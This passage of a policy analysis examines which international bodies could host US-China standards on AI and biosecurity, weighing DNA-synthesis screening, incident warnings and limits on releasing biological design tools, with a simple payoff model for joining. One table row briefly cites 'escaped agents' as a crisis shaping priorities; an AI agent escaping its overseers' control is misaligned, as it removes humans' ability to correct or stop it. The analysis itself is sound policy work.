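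Countries also seek the posts that control a committee's work. A secretariat cannot outvote the members, but it prepares the drafts and schedules the ballots. An American body provides the secretariat for the ISO/IEC committee on AI, whose first chair was a senior manager at Huawei. ISO records show that the proposed Part 3 of the DNA standard would go to a subcommittee whose secretariat is ANSI, so an American body would manage the follow-up to a Chinese-led standard. The parent committee has a German secretariat, and ISO lists a Belt and Road life sciences alliance among the organisations that contribute to its work.

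Competition of this kind did not stop ISO 20688-2, probably because any expert could check its requirements. A minimum sequence length, for example, gives its author no hidden advantage. The NSA's encryption methods failed to win ISO approval because delegates feared that the agency knew of weaknesses they didn't. A test for biological uplift with secret questions would raise the same fear, so ISO is better suited to agreeing on how to run such a test than to approving its questions.

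### Comparing the possible hosts

| Host | Who belongs | What it can do | Do Washington and Beijing both take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | National standards bodies | Adopt voluntary standards by vote | Yes |
| IBBIS | An independent organisation, with no member states | Build screening tools and advise ISO | Not as members |
| Network of AI testing institutes | Ten founders: nine countries and the EU | Compare ways of testing models | Only Washington |
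| UN scientific panel | 40 experts serving as individuals | Summarise evidence | Experts from both; Washington opposed the appointments |
| UN global dialogue | Open to all UN members | Discuss policy | Both may attend; Washington rejects UN governance of AI |
| APEC | 21 Asia-Pacific economies | Adopt non-binding statements | Yes |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Countries that join a Chinese initiative | Promote cooperation; powers unclear | Only Beijing |

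IBBIS, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, is the most specialised. NTI helped set it up, with DNA synthesis as its first task, and it offers suppliers a free screening program called the Common Mechanism. Zakaria and colleagues explain that it chose to be based in Switzerland to avoid seeming aligned with any one country. It has ISO's closest form of liaison with the subcommittee on DNA, so it can contribute to drafts but not vote. IBBIS could write the technical detail that ISO lacks, but it cannot make anyone use that detail. Its American origins may also make Chinese officials cautious. SecureDNA, another free screening system based in Switzerland, has an advantage here because researchers at Tsinghua and MIT helped design it.

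For AI models, the testing institutes have the most relevant experience. Their network began in November 2024 without China, an omission MacCarthy and Schonander regret. In its first joint exercise, members ran the same tests on an American open-weight model and learned that small differences in set-up could change the results. The United States and China would need to account for this before comparing scores. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and described its work as measurement. The change suited the American administration, which disliked the word "safety".

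China does not appear to have joined since. Admitting it would be awkward because China has no single equivalent government institute. Its closest counterpart is an association of universities, laboratories and state research bodies, launched in early 2025. The other members would also have to decide how much to share. MacCarthy and Schonander still see such networks, in which specialised officials meet regularly, as a model for expanding the US-China dialogue later, provided the expanded dialogue does not regulate anyone.

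The UN has the widest membership but the least American support. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on its governance, both limited to non-military uses. When the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, the United States was one of two countries to vote against. American and Chinese experts still serve on the panel. It could describe the evidence on biological design tools in terms that both governments might later cite, but its mandate does not let it recommend rules.

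APEC, the forum of Asia-Pacific economies, includes the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Its ministers adopted a statement on AI in Chengdu in July 2026. Before the November summit in Shenzhen, the Chinese official who chaired the preparatory meetings said that members had reached an important consensus on AI, but he gave no details (Stan, 2026, *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China’s Chen Xu says*). APEC works by consensus and cannot bind its members, but it could run a trial in which regulators compare how they check DNA suppliers. The EU, Britain and India would be absent.

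China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and Xi promoted the idea at that year's APEC summit. MacCarthy and Schonander still called it a proposal in mid-July 2026. Asia Times reported that a few days later, at its conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly from the Global South. The article does not mention the organisation, so those countries may not have joined it. Washington has shown no interest in joining. The organisation might help poorer countries set up screening, but many Americans would see a safety standard that began there as a Chinese project.

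### What have the expert talks produced?

Track II talks have produced clearer statements on AI than the governments have. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior Chinese and Western scientists since 2023, including Andrew Yao of Tsinghua and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. They proposed several "red lines" in Beijing in March 2024, including that no AI system should substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction or violate the biological and chemical weapons conventions. This is close to the standard that biological AI would need, but the scientists did not say how much help counts as substantial or who would measure it.

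The Tsinghua-Brookings talks have mainly produced reports on terminology, which could help the two governments agree on what counts as an AI incident.

There appears to be no public evidence that either set of talks put an idea into an official text. The Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons is the best candidate, because American and Chinese experts had discussed the subject for years. But the Pentagon had already made human control its policy in 2022. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each government accepted the limit for its own reasons and negotiated only when and where to announce it. The red line on weapons is similarly weak evidence, because Biden's October 2023 order had called for tests of that danger five months before the scientists met in Beijing.

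Private talks may have had effects that left no record, such as influencing officials or making it easier for each side to believe that the other meant what it said. The Tianjin Guidelines did become an official UN document, but the idea had come from the Chinese government.

### Harmonised, club, rival or sham standards

The political scientist Daniel Drezner offers a way to predict which of these efforts will succeed. In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), he argues that international rules depend mostly on the great powers, which he defines as the governments with the largest markets. The outcome depends on whether these governments agree with each other and whether other countries' interests conflict with theirs.

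| | Little conflict with other countries | Serious conflict with other countries |
|---|---|---|
| **Great powers agree** | Harmonised standards: nearly everyone adopts the same rules | Club standards: the powers write the rules in a small group and press others to follow |
| **Great powers disagree** | Rival standards: each power gathers supporters behind its own rules | Sham standards: governments sign a text that nobody enforces |

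Drezner wrote mainly about the United States and the European Union, whose dispute over genetically modified crops is his best-known example of rival standards. China's market now clearly qualifies it as a third great power.

DNA screening is closest to the top row. The United States, the EU and China all have reasons to keep dangerous sequences from terrorists, and Zakaria and colleagues find that countries without screening rules have usually never considered them, rather than opposed them. That favours harmonised standards. This could change if governments want to protect suppliers that are cheaper and faster because they do not screen. In that case, Berman would have the largest markets act as a club and make screening a condition of sales and funding.

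Rules on releasing AI models belong in the bottom row because Washington and Beijing disagree about open weights and access. Many countries already use Chinese models, and each power has a venue for gathering supporters. A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times says that Washington is using the AI talks to promote global rules that would hold other nations back, and American officials suspect the same of China's plans. In Drezner's terms, the network of testing institutes is one side of a rivalry rather than a club, because it leaves out one of the great powers.

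If governments insist on including everyone, the most likely result is sham standards. For example, the United States and China could both sign a declaration that AI should never help anyone make a weapon, as long as it specified no test or threshold.

Drezner also expects powerful governments to choose whichever forum suits what they already want. If he is right, moving the dispute over open models from the UN to ISO would not settle it. The gene synthesis standard is only a partial exception. Experts wrote it while their governments were quarrelling, but it lets each supplier decide how to screen and puts nobody in charge of checking. Part 3 would address both how suppliers screen and who checks, so the votes on it will be better evidence of what ISO can do when its members have something to lose.

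## Under what conditions would the United States, China and other major states join?

The United States and China are most likely to keep a common standard if it addresses a danger from third parties, places little burden on honest researchers and is easy to check. Matching rules for DNA screening come closest to meeting these conditions. Incident warnings have more official backing, but nobody has defined what counts as an incident. Binding limits on releasing biological design tools meet few of the conditions. Other states would join mainly to gain access to markets and scientific tools.

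### Five proposals for the talks

MacCarthy and Schonander want technical officials to meet regularly and compare how they test models for a short list of dangers, such as hacking, help with weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. The officials would not bargain or try to agree on a treaty or shared norms. The best evidence for this approach would be an official returning from a meeting and improving a test without being asked. The case for it would weaken if meetings produced only general statements, as in Geneva.

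Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each government would make AI safer for its own security, whatever the other did, and a binding agreement would be a bonus. He would share a technique that made a rival's model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. He thinks talks can't show that the other side is honest, but they quickly show whether its officials have thought hard about a danger.

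Sheehan's approach would gain support if similar safety practices kept appearing in both countries without a deal. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) describes an early example. Shanghai AI Lab developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the results resembled his company's. If either government dropped a safety rule because its rival had none, Sheehan's premise would look doubtful.

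Paul Triolo would go further and have the two governments agree on red lines. His list, which MacCarthy and Schonander quote, covers cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation, model theft and use by non-state actors. The proposal depends on whether states respect red lines when they are tempted to cross them, and the record in cybersecurity is discouraging. All UN members, including China, have affirmed that states should not attack civilian infrastructure in peacetime, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Cyber Redlines and China*. The institute nevertheless wants Washington to draw new red lines, because it believes Chinese hackers are already preparing to sabotage such infrastructure.

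McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* proposes combining narrow safety talks with "maximum pressure" through export controls. McGuire argues that China will not accept limits while it believes it can catch up. In May 2026 he estimated the American lead at eight months and thought tighter controls could extend it to 18 or 24 months. He argues that Beijing would then accept limits on its own models to get limits on American ones, and would fear that the United States could use its superior models to catch it cheating.

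If China offered safety commitments after Washington tightened controls, that would support McGuire's argument. The November rule on rented chips is a partial test. So far China has responded by threatening countermeasures, but a few weeks is too short to settle the matter. Triolo objects in Domino Theory, a news magazine, that such pressure will make technical talks harder. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby suggests instead that Washington loosen controls in return for a safety pact.

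Sheehan, Singer, and MacCarthy and Schonander all reject trading access to chips for safety work. Sheehan argues that a government won't do difficult safety work well if it does it only as a concession. This argument is persuasive for research on controlling AI agents, but less so for DNA screening, because a supplier either stops a dangerous order or ships it, whatever its government's motives.

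Xiao proposes that the two countries start with misuse by non-state actors and name emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. These contacts could later develop into a formal crisis channel. She also suggests voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities. Her plan is the easiest to test, because each government could publish which agency takes emergency calls and the two could time the response to a practice call.

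All five proposals could start with the same meeting. In September, the United States left chip controls out of its proposal on AI incidents, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. That omission suits every proposal except Mallaby's. The proposals differ mostly on what should follow the meeting. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* advises Washington to hold talks but sign no agreement, while the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) calls for the two governments to discuss the pace of AI development.

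### What makes rivals agree?

A threat from third parties can lead rivals to cooperate, as the fear of more states getting nuclear weapons did for the United States and the Soviet Union. In a Brookings discussion about unofficial talks in Geneva, a speaker said that both the United States and China worry about non-state actors obtaining biological weapons. But governments can share a fear and still give it different priority. The United States and China both opposed North Korea's nuclear programme, and Beijing hosted talks about it from 2003. North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006, and China was unwilling to apply enough pressure to risk its neighbour's collapse. China also worries about threats from states. In May 2026, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs warned about states using AI in cyberattacks.

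A narrow subject helps too. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, use the maritime consultations that the two militaries agreed on in 1998 as their model. They conclude that such talks last when officials meet regularly, keep to a limited subject and see some practical value. Even so, China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022 over an American politician's visit to Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. Xi and Barack Obama's 2015 promise not to steal trade secrets by hacking was also narrow, but the newsletter ChinaTalk calls it short-lived and unenforceable.

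Scientists and companies resist rules that slow honest work. DNA screening has spread among large suppliers partly because it doesn't burden most customers. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) lists cheap and easy access for legitimate customers as one of four goals for 2030, alongside screening by more than 80% of suppliers. A light burden doesn't guarantee compliance, though. Since the 1980s, members of the Biological Weapons Convention have promised to file yearly declarations about their laboratories. The declarations require little more than paperwork, but in most years fewer than half of the members filed one.

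The 1963 test ban was possible because countries could check compliance without having to reveal much to each other. But governments have accepted checks that reveal a great deal when they wanted an agreement badly enough. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union each had inspectors living beside one of the other's missile factories.

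Experts disagree most about whether the two sides need comparable capability. Washington and Moscow froze the number of their missile launchers only after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up, which suggests that a weaker state won't agree to stay behind. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a major counterexample, because most of its members accepted permanent inequality. Bessent suggested that an American lead helps, telling CNBC in May that the United States would not be having the same discussions if China were "this far ahead of us".

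Estimates of the US-China AI gap also differ. Bloomberg Intelligence found that the best Chinese models trailed American models on benchmarks by about 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and 3% by October, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Stanford's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7% in March, according to Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026). Each government could therefore choose a figure that supports its negotiating position. None of these figures covers biological design tools, which universities in both countries build without frontier-scale computing.

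Domestic support matters most when a rule needs legislation. Hopkins describes a rare combination of support for DNA screening in the United States, where both parties see it as a security matter and industry wants clear legal duties. But broad support is not always enough. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests, although polls showed that most Americans favoured it. American AI companies are also divided. Triolo observes, in The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*, that the leading laboratories take a harder line on China than the rest of the sector.

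Members also need to gain something that outsiders lack. The Montreal Protocol did this well by restricting trade with non-members. But India went without most nuclear trade for more than 30 years after its 1974 test and still refused to give up its weapons. Market access is a weak incentive for a state that considers the forbidden technology vital to its security.

Finally, a crisis can change priorities within months. McGuire notes that American-Soviet nuclear talks produced nothing substantive before the Cuban Missile Crisis, but led to two agreements in the nine months after it. He may overstate the contrast, since both countries had signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, which banned nuclear explosions there and allowed inspections. A better precedent for AI incidents is the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing until Swedish monitors detected the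 radiation. Five months after the accident, governments adopted a convention requiring countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours, and the United States, the Soviet Union and China all signed it.

A shared crisis does not always lead the United States and China to cooperate. The Covid-19 pandemic killed millions of people and left American and Chinese scientists cooperating less. When each side can blame the other for a crisis, they may do that before they try to work together.

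A government willing to join also needs people who can carry out the agreement. Xiao and the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* both describe an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who can test models rarely have the power to act on the results. The Asia Society sees chemical, biological and nuclear risks as perhaps the most tractable subject to start with. US Energy Department laboratories have run classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since 2024, but China's network of AI safety institutions has no comparable official role.

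### When does joining pay?

A simple calculation shows why a standard that would benefit everyone may fail to attract its first members. Suppose that joining brings a state 2 units of reduced risk. It also brings 4*s* units of market access, where *s* is the share of the world market that members reserve for each other. Joining costs 4 units in compliance, exposure and lost advantage, so:

*net gain = 2 + 4s − 4 = 4s − 2*

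| Share of the market reserved for members | Value of market access | Net gain from joining |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −2 |
| 30% | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| 50% | 2 | 0 |
| 55% | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 4 | 2 |

A state benefits from joining only when the members' share of the market, *s*, exceeds one half. If everyone joined, each state would gain 2 units, but the first state to join would lose 2 if no others followed. All of them could therefore stay out even though each would prefer that everyone joined. Above one half, each new member makes joining more attractive to the next.

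The first members must therefore be large. For example, if American purchasing rules reserved 30% of the synthetic DNA market, China would still lose by joining. If European rules reserved another 25%, China and smaller states would gain slightly by joining. A small country that joined first would bear the cost without changing anyone else's decision.

Founding states gain little from reserving their own markets, because their companies can already sell there. They need another reason to start, such as a strong fear of terrorism. The United States took this kind of first step when it adopted its new screening policy for domestic reasons, without waiting for China.

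The numbers are assumptions, and nobody has measured them. A state gains by joining when *s* is greater than the cost minus the value of the reduced risk, divided by the value of access to the whole market. If the cost fell from 4 units to 3, the threshold would drop to one quarter. If it rose to 5, the threshold would be three quarters, and above 6 even access to the whole market would not be enough. At the original cost of 4, a state that valued the reduced risk at 5 would join even if no other state did.

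Real governments would also disagree about each number. Some benefits would reach countries that had not joined, because every country would be a little safer if most suppliers screened their orders. The formula also assumes that members get access, which for China depends on whether Washington approves any Chinese suppliers.

For openly released models, *s* is close to zero because nobody can reserve a free download for members. A club could reserve something else, such as sensitive data, hosted tools or computing time.

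### The European Union and Britain

The EU could supply the missing share of the market. It can also write rules that bind 27 countries. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a biotechnology law with screening duties for suppliers. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to manage serious risks, but exempts models made solely for scientific research. The EU could therefore add more to a screening standard than to one on biological design tools.

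In return, the EU would probably demand a role in writing the rules and earlier access to American models. Its cyber agency was not invited to use Anthropic's Mythos until about June 2026, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*. If the United States and China presented the EU with a finished text, it could keep its own rules, and global suppliers would face a third set of requirements.

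Britain has a smaller market but more experience of government testing, through its AI Security Institute. In November 2023 it hosted the Bletchley Park summit, where the United States, China, the EU and India signed a declaration that named biotechnology among the areas of particular concern. Britain could run comparison exercises that neither the United States nor China would trust the other to host, but it has little power to block a standard. Its institute has tested leading American models before release, but only under voluntary agreements, and Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model in September. Britain would therefore mainly want guaranteed access to models before release.

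### India and Russia

India makes a large share of the world's vaccines and generic medicines, so screening rules that excluded its laboratories would leave a serious gap. It joined the Australia Group in 2018 and already applies that group's control lists. But China has opposed India's admission to the Nuclear Suppliers Group for years, so India would be wary of any arrangement in which China could judge its application.

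India would probably demand full membership from the start, along with access to tools and data. It could not stop the United States and China from agreeing on a standard, but it could encourage other developing countries to see their arrangement as a cartel. An ISO standard would suit India better than one controlled by the two powers, because India has a vote in ISO and China has no veto.

Russia matters more for its pathogens than for its AI industry. A laboratory near Novosibirsk holds one of the world's two authorised collections of smallpox virus. Russia can also obstruct any forum that works by consensus, as it has done at the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2022 it asked the UN Security Council to investigate its allegations about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and China was the only other member to vote in favour.

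Russia would probably ask for inspections of laboratories that the United States supports abroad, and perhaps for relief from sanctions. Market incentives give Russia little reason to join while those sanctions limit its trade. A screening standard would therefore do better to start without Russia, in a body where Russia cannot block it, and let Russia join later. Limits on dangerous tools are harder to start without Russia, because a tool released there would be available worldwide.

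### What poorer states want from a standard

Poorer countries need tools for designing vaccines, crops and cheap diagnostics, and many of their scientists rely on free downloads. A rule that replaced downloads with managed access would leave those scientists dependent on a foreign company that could cut them off. The American order of June 2026, which briefly cut off everyone's access to Fable 5, showed that this could happen. Chinese models may not be a permanent alternative. Shao's interview with Triolo mentions a Reuters report that Beijing was restricting foreign users' access to some of them.

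An international agreement on sharing influenza samples is a precedent for a fairer bargain. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of a dangerous bird flu virus, complaining that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011 members of the World Health Organization agreed that countries would share such samples and that manufacturers using the system would provide vaccines or other benefits in return. Governments could similarly guarantee poorer states access to hosted biological tools, let local reviewers approve users, and give those states' DNA suppliers free screening software. Without such an offer, these states have good reason to prefer an unrestricted tool to a safer one they might lose access to.

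Fudan University suggests handling crises and misuse in bilateral talks and fair access in wider forums. That would let the United States and China move first on warnings. This split works less well for release limits, because the countries that lose access would have no part in setting them.

### Three packages

The table applies the conditions to three possible agreements. Under the first, the two governments would warn each other of serious AI incidents. Under the second, both countries would adopt similar laws on screening DNA orders and customers. Under the third, they would bind themselves to prevent the open release of biological design tools above an agreed level of danger.

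| Condition | Incident warnings | Matching DNA screening | Binding release limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat from third parties | Partly: misuse, but also the two states' own models | Yes | Partly: terrorists, but also rival states |
| Narrow subject | Not yet: no definition of an incident | Mostly: experts still dispute some sequences | Not yet: no agreed level of danger |
| Low cost to research | Yes | Mostly | No for users of the affected tools |
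| Checks that reveal little | Partly: warnings expose weaknesses, and silence is hard to detect | Yes, through test orders | Partly: releases are public, but private sharing is not |
| Comparable capability | Close enough to exchange warnings | Yes | Roughly, for biological tools |
| Domestic support | Yes, from both leaders | Partly: no American law covering all customers, and no clear Chinese screening duty | No: Washington rejects binding rules |
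| Gains for members | Yes, if warnings arrive | Partly: access to American grant holders | No: outsiders can download tools too |
| A crisis that changes priorities | Partly: Mythos and escaped agents | No | No |

One missing condition can be enough to stop an agreement, so counting the favourable entries would be misleading. For incident warnings, the most important missing condition is an agreed definition of an incident. The two governments could follow the convention adopted after Chernobyl and require a warning whenever an incident could affect the other country, but they would still have to decide whether an AI discovery, such as a weakness in encryption, counts as an incident.

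Participating states would also have to answer each other's calls in a crisis. During the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon above the United States, the American defence secretary tried to use an existing crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call, according to ChinaTalk. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests "selective sharing", starting with limited information, some of it already public, China Daily reports. This would give officials practice before they had to share an embarrassing warning, though it would not test whether they would report a secret failure.

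Matching DNA screening in the two countries would address a common threat and has a workable check, but it mainly lacks a clear legal duty in each country. A contributor to the ChinaFile discussion sees a "small but genuine possibility" of an early US-China consensus on screening. In Wang's article, Kevin Esvelt of MIT raises the problem of split orders, since pieces shorter than 50 base pairs escape the new American policy. To catch split orders across borders, suppliers in the two rival countries would have to share some customer information.

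Secret cheating is a smaller problem for binding release limits than for general AI limits or limits on military research. R Street warns that a government that secretly broke an agreement would gain an edge over one that kept it. But an open release is public and gives the dangerous tool to the rival as well. The harm would still be permanent by the time anyone complained.

The harder problem is deciding which tools to cover. A Brookings article on non-state actors identifies tools for designing viral vectors and engineering proteins as especially high-risk, but gene therapists and drug developers use these tools too. Nuclear inspectors have long experience of separating peaceful work from weapons work, as Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* observes, but nobody has that experience with biological design tools.

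American opposition to binding rules may not be entirely fixed. McGuire wrote in May that nuclear weapons were probably the only military capability for which the two governments would forgo the advantages of AI. Six months later, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement extends beyond nuclear weapons, but "involved" is vague, and neither leader offered the other a way to verify compliance.
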